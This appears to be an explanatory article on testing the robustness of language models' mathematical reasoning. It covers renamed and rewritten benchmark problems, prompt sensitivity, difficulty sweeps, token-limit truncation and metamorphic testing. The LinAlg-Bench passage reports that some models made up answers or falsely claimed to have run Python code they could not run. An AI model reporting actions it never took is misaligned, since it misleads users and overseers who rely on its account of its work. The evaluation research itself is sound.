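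The load is also a crude measure of difficulty. It rates multiplying by 100 as harder than multiplying by 97, and it doesn't account for fractions or decimals, even though decimals are largely what make the phone call problem hard.

Długosz and colleagues also had the eight models write a short Python program for each problem, so that a computer did the arithmetic. Phi-2 then scored 63.0% on the originals and 66.6% on the new instances, so its earlier 20-point drop disappeared. This suggests that phi-2 could often set up the new problems correctly but miscalculated. This test is better evidence than the statistical adjustment because it removes the arithmetic instead of estimating its difficulty. But asking for a program also changes the instructions, and models may have seen many similar programs in training, so the result isn't conclusive.

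A tester can reduce the confound by choosing new values that have as many digits and decimals as the originals and need the same kind of calculation. Changing only the names avoids it almost entirely, but the correct answer stays the same, so a model that has memorised the answer can still repeat it. The small effect of new names in the 2024 experiment therefore does not rule out contamination.

### Renamed variables and rewritten stories

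*An Investigation of Robustness of LLMs in Mathematical Reasoning* (Hao, Zhai and Wan, 2025) tests renaming on harder problems. Its benchmark, PutnamGAP, uses 1,051 problems set between 1938 and 2024 in the Putnam Competition, a mathematics contest for university students in North America. Each problem has four renamed versions, which replace the variable names with descriptive names, unrelated words, misleading words or random strings of letters, without changing the mathematics or the answer. For example, a radius $r$ might become "radius", "monument", "perimeterlength" or "qzxwvtnp".

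They also made a fifth version that kept the plan of the proof but changed the problem and its answer. Language models generated these rewrites, and a version passed only if five separate runs of OpenAI's o3 model all approved it twice in a row.

Across 18 models, renaming had little effect on overall accuracy. Descriptive names made almost no difference, and the most damaging kind of renaming lowered the median model's score by 2.1 points, compared with 10.3 points for the rewritten problems. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, fell from 78.4% on the originals to 63.5% on the rewrites, and o3 fell from 51.5% to 38.6%.

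Hao and colleagues also report that, after renaming, the median model missed 40% of the problems it had solved in their original form. This figure counts only the losses. Suppose a model solves 400 of 1,000 originals and then misses 160 of those after renaming. If its overall score falls by only 2 points, it must also have solved 140 problems that it missed before, so gains offset most of the losses. Each model attempted each version only once, so some of these gains and losses would probably have occurred if it had tried the original again. The same caution applies to the 70% loss on rewritten problems, but there the net drop is much larger.

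The rewrites bring back the question of difficulty. One problem asks for the best proportions of a buoy made from a cylinder and two cones, and its answer is a height-to-radius ratio of $\tfrac{2}{5}\sqrt{5}$. The rewritten version has one cone and different rules about which surfaces count. The steps are the same, but they now lead to

$$15x^3 - 32x^2 + 96x - 128 = 0,$$

whose positive root is about 1.552. A student could follow the same plan in both versions and still find the second one harder to finish. One example does not show how common this is, but the drop on rewritten problems cannot all be put down to a failure to transfer the plan.

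Hao and colleagues found a sign that failures on renamed problems differ from failures on rewritten ones. They took problems that four models had solved originally but missed after either change, and gave the models the opening of an expert's solution. On renamed problems, 90 attempts succeeded only with this help and 28 only without it. On rewritten problems, the help made no statistically significant difference, but that comparison probably had fewer cases because each problem had only one rewritten version and four renamed ones.

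*GSM-SEM* (Singh, Tu and colleagues, 2026) used language models to change the stories in GSM8K problems while keeping the calculations the same. For example, a problem about bacteria that infect people might become one about a rumour that spreads. The numbers and the answer stay the same, so larger numbers cannot explain a drop in accuracy. Two people checked every problem. In 14 tests of recent models, some of them the same model with different amounts of reasoning, accuracy fell by 2.6 to 6.8 points. Paraphrasing the problems had less effect, and lowered the accuracy of GPT-5 with medium reasoning by only 0.1 points.

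These drops are probably larger than the effect of a new story alone because of how Singh and colleagues selected the problems. They gave each rewritten problem to three other models. When all three models agreed, the researchers treated the problem as potentially easy and kept it only if its wording was moderately similar to the original. This tends to remove problems that most models can solve, so the remaining ones would be harder even if the new stories had no effect. Under the strictest filter, the average drop reached about 28%. The experiment shows that recent models fail on some simple rewritten problems, and testers can use the filter to find them. An unfiltered sample would give a better estimate of the average effect.

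### Changing the prompt around the question

The prompt for a test question may also contain instructions, worked examples and rules for the answer, and changing these can alter the score even when the question stays the same. Długosz and colleagues tested this by rewriting the eight worked examples. Llama-3-8B scored 55.0% on the original questions with the standard prompt, 21.0% when the examples were worded slightly differently, and 16.0% when they also listed the given quantities under headings. Many of its responses were empty. With the standard prompt, changing the names and numbers in the questions had lowered its score by only 7.6 points.

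The prompt can also change the variant effect. Gemma-2B lost 10.1 points on new instances with the reworded examples but gained 2.5 points with the headings. Długosz and colleagues suggest that the headings help it keep track of which number belongs to which object. That is plausible, but its score on the original questions also fell, from 21.0% with the reworded examples to 12.0% with the headings, which accounts for most of the difference between the two effects. Five of the eight models had no significant variant effect under any of the four alternative prompts, two of which asked for programs. A drop that appears with only one prompt is weak evidence about a model's reasoning in general.

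Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, made small changes both to questions and to the text around them, across six multiple-choice benchmarks. The changes to questions included typos, extra spaces and paraphrases. The changes around them included stray spaces, line breaks or quotation marks at the ends of the prompt, as well as added text such as a persona or an emotional phrase. The table gives the drop in points from the worst change of each kind, averaged over the benchmarks:

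| Model | Typos, spacing and similar | Paraphrase | Stray characters around the prompt | Added text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 0.4 | 1.9 | 1.6 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 5.7 | 0.8 | 4.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.5 | 0.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.4 | 0.0 | 21.6 | 14.8 |

Damaging the words of the question lowered all four models' scores by similar amounts. Stray characters at the ends of the prompt barely affected the two commercial models' scores but lowered Llama-3.1-8B's by more than 20 points. These figures come from the worst change in each group, so a typical change lowers scores less. The models also had to answer with a single letter. When Claude Opus 4.5 reasoned first, its score fell by an average of 2.4 points across three of the most harmful changes, compared with 2.8 without reasoning.

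Romanou and colleagues also divided the variance of each model's results into two parts. If $Y$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, then

$$\mathrm{Var}(Y) = \mathrm{Var}_q\big(\mathbb{E}_w[Y \mid q]\big) + \mathbb{E}_q\big[\mathrm{Var}_w(Y \mid q)\big],$$

where $q$ is the question and $w$ is the version of the prompt. The first part comes from some questions being harder than others, and the second from the same question getting different results in different versions. The second part made up about half of the variance for most open-weight models and more than a quarter for the commercial ones. Each version had only one run, so this share also includes any random variation between runs and is an upper limit on the effect of the changes.

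Changing versions can account for a large share of the variance even when few answers change. Suppose a model always answers 96 of 100 questions correctly and answers each of the other four correctly in half of the versions. Its accuracy is 98%, and its total variance is 0.98 × 0.02 = 0.0196. The part due to changing versions is 0.04 × 0.25 = 0.01, or 51% of the total, and it all comes from those four questions. Identifying them is more useful for finding failure regions than knowing the percentage.

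The simplest precaution when testing a template is to use the same prompt for the original question and every new instance. This keeps the comparison fair, but the result may still depend on that one prompt. To check, the tester can treat the prompt as another slot and run every instance with several versions of it.

### Newer models

New names and numbers seem to lower scores by fewer percentage points in several newer models. Singh and colleagues ran the GSM-Symbolic questions without their own story changes, so the filter does not affect these results. Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 0.9 points, GPT-5 with medium reasoning lost 1.3, o3 lost 2.2, GPT-4.1 lost 3.3 and Llama 4 Maverick lost 3.5. The 20 small models in the re-evaluation lost 5.3 points on average. The comparison is rough because Singh and colleagues used no worked examples, ran each question at least five times and graded answers differently.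 Small drops are also not new, since GPT-4o lost only 0.1 points in 2024.

Part of the improvement arises because high scores leave limited room for a drop. GPT-5's results imply an accuracy of about 97% on the original questions. A fall of 1.3 points raises its error rate from about 3% to 4.3%, which is roughly 40% more wrong answers. The increase supports only weak conclusions, though, because Vendrow and colleagues found faults in about 5% of GSM8K questions.

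The larger changes still clearly lowered stronger models' scores. GPT-5 with medium reasoning lost 7.6 points when both the numbers and the story changed, although the filter probably inflates that figure. In PutnamGAP, the five strongest models lost 10 to 12 points more on rewritten problems than on renamed ones. Hao and colleagues report that a large gap remained in a newer model they tested separately.

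Most of this evidence comes from models released in 2025 or earlier, and it does not show how large the effect is in the frontier models of late 2026. GSM-Symbolic is now a poor way to measure the effect, because strong models make so few errors on it and its templates are public. A better test would use unpublished templates that the models solve perhaps 60 to 80% of the time, with new values that keep each question as difficult as the original. It would also need several hundred templates, because with 100 original questions even a drop of seven points can be hard to distinguish from chance.

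## What appears when a parameter is pushed to the edge of its range?

Changing the names and numbers in a question usually leaves it about as hard as before. A *sweep* moves one slot through its range, and often beyond it, while the other slots stay fixed, which can make the question steadily harder. Software testers' long-standing rules for choosing which input values to try are a useful starting point.

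*Boundary Value Test Input Generation Using Prompt Engineering with LLMs* (Guo, Li and Tsuchiya, 2025) describes two ways to choose test inputs for software. *Equivalence partitioning* groups inputs that a program should handle in the same way, so that a few values can represent each group. *Boundary-value analysis* adds tests at the limits of each group, where mistakes are common. A typical one is the off-by-one error, in which a program uses a value one step too high or too low.

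### Testing the limits of one slot

Suppose a phone company charges $0.50 a minute and takes 20% off any bill over $10. The slot is the length of the call, from 1 to 60 whole minutes. A 20-minute call costs exactly $10, so calls of 1 to 20 minutes form a class without the discount and calls of 21 to 60 minutes form a class with it. The tester tries a typical value from each class, then the values at, just inside and just outside each limit:

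| Minutes | Why the tester tries it | Correct bill |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | just outside the range | $0.00 |
| 1 | lowest allowed value | $0.50 |
| 2 | just inside the range | $1.00 |
| 10 | typical call without the discount | $5.00 |
| 19 | just below the discount limit | $9.50 |
| 20 | last call without the discount | $10.00 |
| 21 | first call with the discount | $8.40 |
| 40 | typical call with the discount | $16.00 |
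| 59 | just inside the range | $23.60 |
| 60 | highest allowed value | $24.00 |
| 61 | just outside the range | $24.40 |

If a programmer gives the discount on bills of $10 or more, the program wrongly charges $8 for a 20-minute call but gets the other 59 lengths right. Testing ten random lengths would miss the fault about 85% of the time, but the table catches it.

If the price is also a slot, the limit depends on it. At $0.40 a minute, the discount starts after 25 minutes instead of 20. Guo and colleagues give the condition $a + b \le 5$ as an example of this problem. Neither variable has a limit of its own, so the tester has to look for the boundary in combinations of values.

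A tester can put the same questions to a language model, and should include a 20-minute call, which costs exactly $10, because a model might treat "over $10" as "$10 or more". But boundary-value analysis usually takes its limits from a specification, and the specification of a question doesn't show where a model fails. A language model has no line of code that compares the length of the call with 20. It might fail only at 37 minutes, and a correct answer at 10 minutes is weak evidence that it will be correct at 13. The tester therefore has to find the model's boundaries by measuring its failure rate across the range, with several runs at each value.

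A program should reject values outside its specified range, such as a 61-minute call when the limit is 60, whereas a language model will answer the question. Testers of language models therefore often try values further and further outside the original range until failures become common.

### Larger matrices

Problem size is the easiest slot to push to the edge of its range, and generators such as those in Reasoning Gym have settings for it. *LinAlg-Bench* (Agarwal, Rajbhar and Tariq J., 2026) tested ten models on problems about square matrices (grids of numbers) with three, four or five rows. One task was to find the determinant, a single number computed from the whole matrix. For a 2×2 matrix with top row $a$, $b$ and bottom row $c$, $d$, the determinant is $ad - bc$.

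A common way to find the determinant of a larger grid is to break the grid into smaller ones. The solver multiplies each number in the top row by the determinant of the grid left after deleting that number's row and column, then alternately adds and subtracts the products. A 3×3 determinant contains three 2×2 determinants, a 4×4 contains 12 and a 5×5 contains 60. The method is the same at every size, so a model that handles the small grids can evidently apply it.

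Each model answered 50 determinant problems of each size once, without tools, between December 2025 and May 2026. These are the percentages correct:

| Model | 3×3 | 4×4 | 5×5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen3-235B | 96 | 98 | 90 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 100 | 94 | 74 |
| GPT-5.2 | 100 | 100 | 54 |
| Mistral Large | 100 | 94 | 36 |
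| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100 | 78 | 12 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100 | 86 | 4 |
| GPT-4o | 98 | 22 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 92 | 26 | 0 |

A test that used only 3×3 grids would have rated Claude Sonnet 4.5, Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-4o as almost perfect. On 5×5 grids they solved six, two and none of the 50 problems. The models also reached their limits at different sizes. GPT-4o already failed most 4×4 problems, while o1 and Gemini made no errors at any size, so the test did not find their limits. (The paper's text says that only three models exceeded 50% on 5×5 determinants, but its own results show five.)

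Some decline is inevitable because more steps allow more mistakes. A 5×5 grid contains five times as many 2×2 determinants as a 4×4 grid. If each carried the same independent risk of error, Llama's 86% on 4×4 grids would fall to 0.86⁵, or 47%, on 5×5 grids, but it scored 4%. The same calculation gives 73% for Mistral Large and 29% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, both more than twice their actual scores. Something besides the number of steps probably made the larger grids harder, such as bigger intermediate numbers or longer gaps between related steps.

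Agarwal and colleagues propose that models run out of working memory and then stop calculating. Across all nine tasks, the share of wrong responses that abandoned the calculation or made up an answer rose from 17% on 3×3 grids to 47% on 5×5 grids. In some of these responses, the model claimed to have run Python code that it could not run. However, about four-fifths of the outright abandonments on 5×5 grids were on a different task, finding eigenvalues, which requires solving a degree-five equation. At most about 50 of the 265 wrong determinants could have ended that way, so this shift does not explain most of the failures in the table.

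In a separate test with 30 problems per format, GPT-5.2 solved 14 of the 5×5 determinants when the grid was written in LaTeX, and 26 or 27 when it was a plain table or list. Mistral Large did better with LaTeX. GPT-5.2's apparent limit at 5×5 therefore depends heavily on the prompt, which a tester who varied only the grid size would have missed.

### Do sharp thresholds show that reasoning has broken down?

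Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, ran sweeps on nine kinds of puzzle, including Sudoku, Rubik's Cube and the Tower of Hanoi. They gave each puzzle five or six levels of difficulty and used a program to check the answers. They define the threshold as the level where accuracy changes fastest:

$$\lambda^* = \arg\max_\lambda \left|\frac{d\,\mathrm{Acc}(\lambda)}{d\lambda}\right|,$$

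where $\lambda$ is the difficulty and $\mathrm{Acc}(\lambda)$ is the success rate at that difficulty. Averaged over the puzzles and the six models, the steepest drop came between levels 3 and 4.

The thresholds varied a lot between puzzles. All six models solved the first three levels of a puzzle about measuring water with two jugs, but only Gemini 3 Pro Preview solved the fourth and none solved the fifth. GPT-5 Pro did best overall, with about 80% of its answers correct. It solved all six levels of a logic puzzle that most of the others failed from level 3 onwards. But only DeepSeek V3.2 solved the hardest Rubik's Cube level.

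The formula will find a steepest point on almost any declining curve, so it cannot show that a drop is abrupt. The result also depends on how far apart the levels are. If one level of the Tower of Hanoi has four discs and the next has eight, a gradual decline between them will look abrupt.

Utsho and colleagues expect accuracy to decline gradually if a model really follows an algorithm, and to fall abruptly if it relies on familiar patterns. But they also give a formula that makes this test unreliable. The Tower of Hanoi is a stack of discs that the solver must move to another peg, one disc at a time, without ever placing a larger disc on a smaller one. With $n$ discs, the shortest solution has $2^n - 1$ moves. If each move is correct with probability $p$, the whole solution is correct with a probability of about

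$$p^{\,2^n-1}.$$

The table shows this probability for a solver that follows the right method but makes occasional slips:

| Discs | Moves | Success with 1 slip per 100 moves | Success with 1 slip per 1,000 moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15 | 86% | 99% |
| 6 | 63 | 53% | 94% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | under 0.1% | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 0% | 2% |

The solver in the third column falls from 86% to 8% with four more discs, although its method and its reliability on each move stay the same. Cutting its error rate per move to a tenth delays the drop by only about three discs. A model that carries out an algorithm imperfectly could therefore produce a steep curve.

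The error rate per move would be more informative. If it stays constant as the puzzle grows, the added length explains the fall in accuracy. If it rises, the larger puzzle adds some new difficulty, as the larger determinants seem to.

The Sudoku results need a different explanation. Only two models solved even the easiest level, so there is no threshold to find for the others. The models had to read the grid and write the answer as a string of 81 characters, and trouble with that format may have contributed to their failures.

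In another puzzle, red and blue checkers swap sides. The rules allow a checker to jump only over one of the other colour, but the checking program accepts a jump over either colour, so some illegal solutions could pass.

### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

Similar puzzle tests caused a public argument in 2025, when Parshin Shojaee, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*. They tested models that write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, using the Tower of Hanoi, checker jumping, river crossing and block stacking. Accuracy fell to zero once each puzzle passed a certain size. Near that point the models also began to write less reasoning, although they had not reached their output limit. The paper presents this as a limit on how far such models can reason.

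Alex Lawsen replied with *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, which lists Anthropic's Claude Opus as a co-author. It argues that some solutions were too long for the models to print and that some river-crossing puzzles had no solution. Lawsen later said he wrote it as a joke and that it contained mistakes, but anyone can check both objections with a little mathematics.

Developers limit the length of a model's response, which they measure in *tokens*, or words and pieces of words. At roughly ten tokens a move, the solution to a ten-disc Tower of Hanoi takes about 10,000 tokens, and each extra disc doubles the length. The main experiments allowed 64,000 tokens. Listing every move for 13 discs takes about 82,000, so any model would score zero from that size up, however well it reasoned.

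But accuracy was already close to zero at around ten discs, where the list would fill only about a sixth of the token limit. The limit could still matter there if the model used most of its tokens on reasoning first. A model might also leave out the full list because it is so long, and the reply cites responses that described the pattern and then stopped. Those responses fail the test as set, but they are not evidence that the model failed to track the discs' positions.

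The reply also reports that several models could write a short program to print the moves for 15 discs. This avoids the length problem but measures a different skill. Programs for the Tower of Hanoi appear in many textbooks, so a model may recall one without being able to carry out a thousand moves correctly.

The objection about unsolvable puzzles is simply right. In the river-crossing puzzle, each actor has an agent, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is also there. The Apple study used a boat for three people in its larger puzzles, including those with six or more pairs. Six pairs cannot cross in such a boat, for the following reasons:

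- When there are agents on both banks, every actor must be on the same bank as their own agent, so each bank holds only complete pairs.
- The trip that first takes agents across carries at most three of them, which leaves at least three pairs on the starting bank.
- Someone must bring the boat back. Either all the agents who crossed return, which undoes the progress, or one complete pair returns, which leaves at least four pairs on the starting bank.
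- The next trip can take one pair, since two pairs need four seats, and this only reverses the previous trip. The alternative is to take all the remaining agents at once, but there are at least four of them.

The agents can therefore never all get across, and adding pairs does not help. The correct answer is that the puzzle has no solution, but the grading program required a list of moves. The tester could have caught the error with a simple search. Utsho and colleagues count $2^{2n+1}$ possible arrangements of $n$ pairs and a boat, or 8,192 for six pairs, which a computer can check almost instantly.

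Token limits and impossible puzzles invalidate evidence from the largest puzzles in the sweep, but they don't explain failures on short, solvable ones. *The Illusion of Thinking* reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the five-disc Tower of Hanoi, which takes 31 moves, but failed a river-crossing puzzle with three pairs, which takes 11. This result fits the narrower claim that the model handled one kind of puzzle much better than another, and the paper suggests that the crossing puzzle may have been rarer in the training data.

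The later puzzle study by Utsho and colleagues only partly avoids the problem with output limits. It separates complete but wrong answers from responses it labels "collapse", which include every response that is unreadable or unfinished when the tokens run out. The token limit did not increase with the level, so this label can cover both a model that had gone wrong and one that was still making progress.

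### Answers that were cut off

Yang and Hou (2026), in *Accuracy Hides How Language Models Fail*, measured how often this matters by recording whether each response finished and contained an answer before judging whether the answer was correct. They gave three Qwen models and two DeepSeek models 150 competition-style problems from the MATH benchmark, with extended reasoning turned off and a limit of 2,048 tokens.

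The grading program did not count 77 of the Qwen models' 450 responses as correct. Of those 77, 49 (nearly two-thirds) had hit the limit without giving a final answer. A tester who saw only the accuracy could easily have mistaken these unfinished responses for mathematical errors. The same models had no unfinished responses on ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice science test with the same limit.

Raising the token limit can show how an unfinished response might have ended. The DeepSeek models ran out of tokens without an answer in only five of 300 responses. With a limit of 8,192 tokens, all five finished, three with correct answers and two with wrong ones. Five cases are too few to estimate a general rate, but they show that a cut-off response should not be assumed correct or treated as a failure of reasoning. Yang and Hou did not rerun the Qwen models on MATH with the higher limit, so it is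 unknown how many of the 49 unfinished Qwen responses would have been correct.

Many of the finished answers counted as failures appear to have been correct but written in a form the grading program did not recognise. Yang and Hou used three other language models to recheck 164 responses that the program had not accepted, and all three marked 118 of them correct. The three models may share some errors, but they matched the known answer on all 100 control items.

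A token limit can create a false threshold in a sweep, because larger problems need longer answers. Suppose correct solutions take about 1,500 tokens at one size and 6,000 at the next. With a limit of 4,000, a model's accuracy could fall from near-perfect to zero without a mathematical error. Agarwal and colleagues labelled cut-off responses separately when they classified the errors in LinAlg-Bench, but still counted them as wrong in the accuracy figures. Three of the ten models also had a limit of 16,384 tokens, twice the usual limit.

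The tester can avoid mistaking cut-off responses for mathematical errors by reporting, at every size, how many responses were cut off, how many finished with a wrong answer and how many were correct. Rerunning the cut-off responses with a higher limit shows whether the failure threshold moves. If users face the same limit, a cut-off answer is still a failure for them, but the remedy is a higher limit or a shorter answer format rather than an improvement in the model's mathematics.

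### Increasing the disturbance around a question

A sweep can also keep the problem the same size and make its presentation progressively worse. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, August 2026), a single-author preprint, did this with the 100 original questions behind GSM-Symbolic. A language model generated versions of the questions using seven families of changes with five levels each. Automatic checks removed about a fifth of these versions, leaving 4,473 tests.

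Six of the families keep the correct answer the same. They reword the question, add typing errors, disrupt the layout, insert irrelevant sentences, pad the question with unnecessary detail, or add conflicting instructions such as "ignore". The seventh makes the question unanswerable, so the model should point out the problem instead of giving a number.

Golsefid defines a model's *collapse point* as the lowest level at which its accuracy falls below 80% of its accuracy on the unchanged questions:

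$$\mathrm{CP} = \min\{k : \mathrm{acc}(L_k) < 0.8 \times \mathrm{acc}(L_0)\}.$$

For example, o4-mini answered 98% of the unchanged questions correctly, so it collapses when its accuracy drops below 78.4%. The table gives the collapse points, with a dash where accuracy never fell below the line:

| Change to the question | o4-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o-mini | Phi-4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
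| Rewording | – | – | – | – |
| Typing errors | – | – | – | 2 |
| Layout | – | – | – | – |
| Irrelevant sentences | – | – | 1 | – |
| Padding | – | – | 3 | – |
| Conflicting instructions | 5 | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| Unanswerable question | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 |

The results suggest that models differ in their particular weaknesses as well as in their general robustness. GPT-4o-mini was much better than Phi-4-mini on the unchanged questions, but it was the only model to collapse when the question contained irrelevant or unnecessary text. Phi-4-mini was the only one to collapse because of typing errors.

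Averaged over all seven families, accuracy drops sharply at level 5, from 98% on the unchanged questions to 65% for o4-mini and from 94% to 46% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Much of this drop comes from the unanswerable questions, whose five levels are different kinds of problem rather than degrees of the same one. Level 1 leaves out necessary information, for example, while level 5 contains an impossible premise. The three commercial models flagged only 7 to 8% of the impossible premises, and Phi-4-mini flagged 47%. This is a serious weakness, but it would appear at level 1 if Golsefid had put impossible premises first.

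The collapse point also favours weaker models by allowing them a lower accuracy. Phi-4-mini scored 72% on the unchanged questions, so it can fall to 58% without collapsing, while o4-mini would collapse at 78%.

Chance can also produce a collapse, because the definition uses the first level where accuracy falls below the line. The conflicting-instructions family averages about 120 tests per level, which gives a standard error of about four percentage points. A model whose true accuracy was two points above the line at all five levels would still score below it on at least one level about 84% of the time. A safer rule would require accuracy to be clearly below the line and to stay there at higher levels.

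### Questions that a model passes half the time

Researchers also use "boundary" for questions that a model passes on about half of its runs. These questions need not have an extreme value in any slot. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (Wang, Yu and Zhang, 2026) introduces Dynamic Boundary Evaluation, a method built around such questions. One of its categories tests whether a model can follow several writing constraints at once. Each item combines one of 823 writing requests with constraints from a list of 83. For example, an item might ask for a description of a market in exactly four sentences without any commas. With three constraints per item, there are about 76 million combinations before incompatible constraints are ruled out.

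The method puts models and items on the same scale with the *Rasch model*, a formula from educational testing. If model $m$ has ability $\theta_m$ and item $x$ has difficulty $\beta_x$, the probability that the model passes is

$$P(\text{pass}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_m - \beta_x)}}.$$

A model passes an item half the time when its ability equals the item's difficulty. A model with an ability of 1 would pass an item of difficulty −1 on 88% of runs and an item of difficulty 3 on 12%.

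Items that a model passes about half the time are the most useful for measuring its ability. If a model passes almost everything, the tester learns that it is better than the items require but not by how much. In the Rasch model, $N$ runs of an item with pass probability $p$ provide $N p(1-p)$ units of information about the model's ability. Forty runs provide 10 units when $p$ is 0.5 but only 0.8 when $p$ is 0.98, so one item at 0.5 provides about as much information as 13 items at 0.98.

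Wang and colleagues ran each item 40 times on each of nine reference models. They kept an item if at least one model passed it between 20% and 80% of the time, then estimated item difficulties and model abilities together. Testing of a new model starts with these items. If the model is too strong or too weak for them, a search combines requests and constraints to make new ones. The search gives an item with an observed pass rate of $\hat{p}$ a reward of $1 - 2|\hat{p} - 0.5|$, which is highest at 50%. QuickScope instead looks for the hardest questions when it searches over settings such as depth and size.

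A cell with a 50% failure rate may contain no boundary items, because a model might always solve the problems with even numbers and always fail those with odd numbers.

The Rasch model also assumes that items have the same order of difficulty for every language model, and a failure region breaks that assumption. Suppose a model's ability is two points above an item's difficulty. By the Rasch formula, the model should pass about 35 of 40 runs. If it passes only 10, chance is unlikely to explain the gap, and the model probably has trouble with something specific in the item, such as one of its constraints. The tester can then put the same constraint into other requests to see whether the model fails there too.

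## What can be tested when the correct answer is not known?

The sweeps and puzzles in the last section needed an oracle, which is a way to check whether an answer is correct, such as a formula for a determinant or a program that checked moves. Many tasks have no oracle. No formula gives the correct summary of a news article, and labelling thousands of answers by hand is slow and expensive. Software testers call this the *oracle problem*. They often check something weaker than the full answer instead, such as a condition that every correct output must meet, or a relation that must hold between the outputs for two related inputs.

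### Stating a property

In 2000, Claessen and Hughes introduced QuickCheck, a tool that checks conditions of the first kind in Haskell programs. The programmer states a *property*, a condition that should hold for every valid input, and QuickCheck tests it on many random inputs. This method is called *property-based testing*. A *generator* produces the inputs, and programmers can write their own generator if the inputs need a particular form.

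*A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests* (Naziri, Qin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a function that sorts a list of integers. A generator produces random lists, some empty or with repeated numbers, and the test checks that each output is in order. Nobody has to write down the correct output for any list. But a faulty function that drops some numbers would pass, because the remaining numbers are still in order. To catch this fault, the tester needs a second property, that the output contains exactly the same numbers as the input.

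A random input that fails often contains details unrelated to the failure. QuickCheck and Hypothesis, a similar tool for Python, therefore *shrink* it to a smaller input that still fails. *Multicore Programming in Erlang* (Wiger, 2008) shows a test that checks whether a number is gone from a list after a function deletes it. The test failed when the function deleted −8 from [5, −13, −8, −8, −9]. To shrink this list, a tool tries simpler versions and keeps each one that still fails. It can remove 5, −13 and −9, which leaves [−8, −8]. Removing either remaining number makes the test pass, so the tool stops.

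The short list makes it easy to see that the test failed because the function deletes only the first copy of a number. Erlang's documentation says the function should do this, so the mistake is in the property, which a tester can get wrong as easily as an answer key.

Property-based testing can also work on a language model's answers. For example, a tester could ask a model to sort random lists of names, then check that each answer is in order and that no name is missing.

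Shrinking suits templates particularly well. Deleting words from a question can make it meaningless, but a tester who simplifies one slot at a time always has a complete question with a known answer. Suppose a model always fails the egg problem when a tray holds 17 eggs, and the tester first sees this failure with 332 eggs and 19 trays. Shrinking might go as follows:

| Change | New question | Model's answer | Keep the change? |
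|---|---|---|---|
| 19 trays to 2 | 43 eggs, 2 trays of 17 | wrong | yes |
| 9 eggs left over to 1 | 35 eggs, 2 trays of 17 | wrong | yes |
| capacity of 17 to 2 | 5 eggs, 2 trays of 2 | right | no |
| capacity of 17 to 16 | 33 eggs, 2 trays of 16 | right | no |

The final question, which has 35 eggs and two trays of 17, suggests that 17 causes the failure, so the tester can try other questions that contain that number.

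### Comparing two answers

*From Untestable to Testable* (Terragni, 2026) traces *metamorphic testing* to a 1998 report by T. Y. Chen, S. C. Cheung and S. M. Yiu. A *metamorphic relation* is a rule for how the output should change, or stay the same, when the input changes in a known way. For instance, a program that squares numbers should give the same result for 7 and −7. A tester who doesn't know the square of 7 can still report a fault if the two results differ.

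The tester starts with a *source input* $x_1$ and changes it to make a *follow-up input* $x_2$. If $f$ is the program or model under test, the relation has the form

$$R_i(x_1, x_2) \Rightarrow R_o\big(f(x_1), f(x_2)\big).$$

Here $R_i$ describes how the inputs are related, and $R_o$ describes how the outputs should then be related.

Consider this word problem: Nora has 14 stamps. Her aunt gives her 9 stamps. Her uncle gives her 6 stamps. How many stamps does Nora have now? Three relations apply:

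- Changing Nora's name to Lucy leaves the answer unchanged.
- Doubling all three quantities doubles the answer.
- Swapping the sentences about the aunt and the uncle leaves the answer unchanged.

The table shows the correct answers and those of three models that each make a different mistake:

| Version | Correct | Counts only the gifts | Adds one too many | Subtracts the last gift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
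| Original | 29 | 15 | 30 | 17 |
| Renamed | 29 | 15 | 30 | 17 |
| Doubled | 58 | 30 | 59 | 34 |
| Reordered | 29 | 15 | 30 | 11 |
| Relation violated | none | none | doubling | reordering |

The model that counts only the gifts is wrong every time but satisfies all three relations. A model that always answered zero would also satisfy them. Different relations detect different mistakes, and some mistakes violate none of them.

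Doubling works here because the answer is a sum of the quantities. It fails in the egg problem, where doubling every number gives 176 eggs and 14 trays of 24. Those trays can hold 336 eggs, so none are left over. Doubling only the eggs and the trays works, because 176 − 14 × 12 = 8, which is twice the original answer of 4. A tester therefore has to understand how the answer depends on the numbers, even without knowing the answer.

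A relation can also expose a faulty answer key, such as the earlier rule that divides the number of eggs by the capacity of one tray and takes the remainder. With 17 eggs and 5 trays of 3, the rule gives 2, which is correct. Doubling the eggs and trays to 34 and 10 should double the answer to 4, but the rule gives 1.

If the relation is valid, a violation proves that at least one of the two answers is wrong, though not which one. The probability of a violation therefore cannot exceed the sum of the two failure rates:

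$$P(\text{violation}) \le r_{\text{source}} + r_{\text{follow-up}}.$$

For example, if 20% of pairs violate a valid relation, the average failure rate over the source and follow-up questions is at least 10%. The actual rate could be much higher, because two wrong answers may still satisfy the relation. A tester can use this lower bound to find a weak cell without labelled answers, but a low violation rate does not show that a cell is safe.

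### How CheckList brought these tests to language

CheckList, which Marco Tulio Ribeiro and three colleagues published in 2020, applied similar ideas to programs that process language. It combines a list of abilities, such as understanding negation, with three types of test:

- A *minimum functionality test* checks simple cases with known answers. For example, a program that rates reviews should recognise "The food was not good" as negative.
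- An *invariance test* makes a change that should not affect the output, such as replacing one city's name with another in a hotel review.
- A *directional expectation test* makes a change that should move the output in a known direction, if it moves at all. Adding "The service was terrible" to a review should not make its rating more positive.

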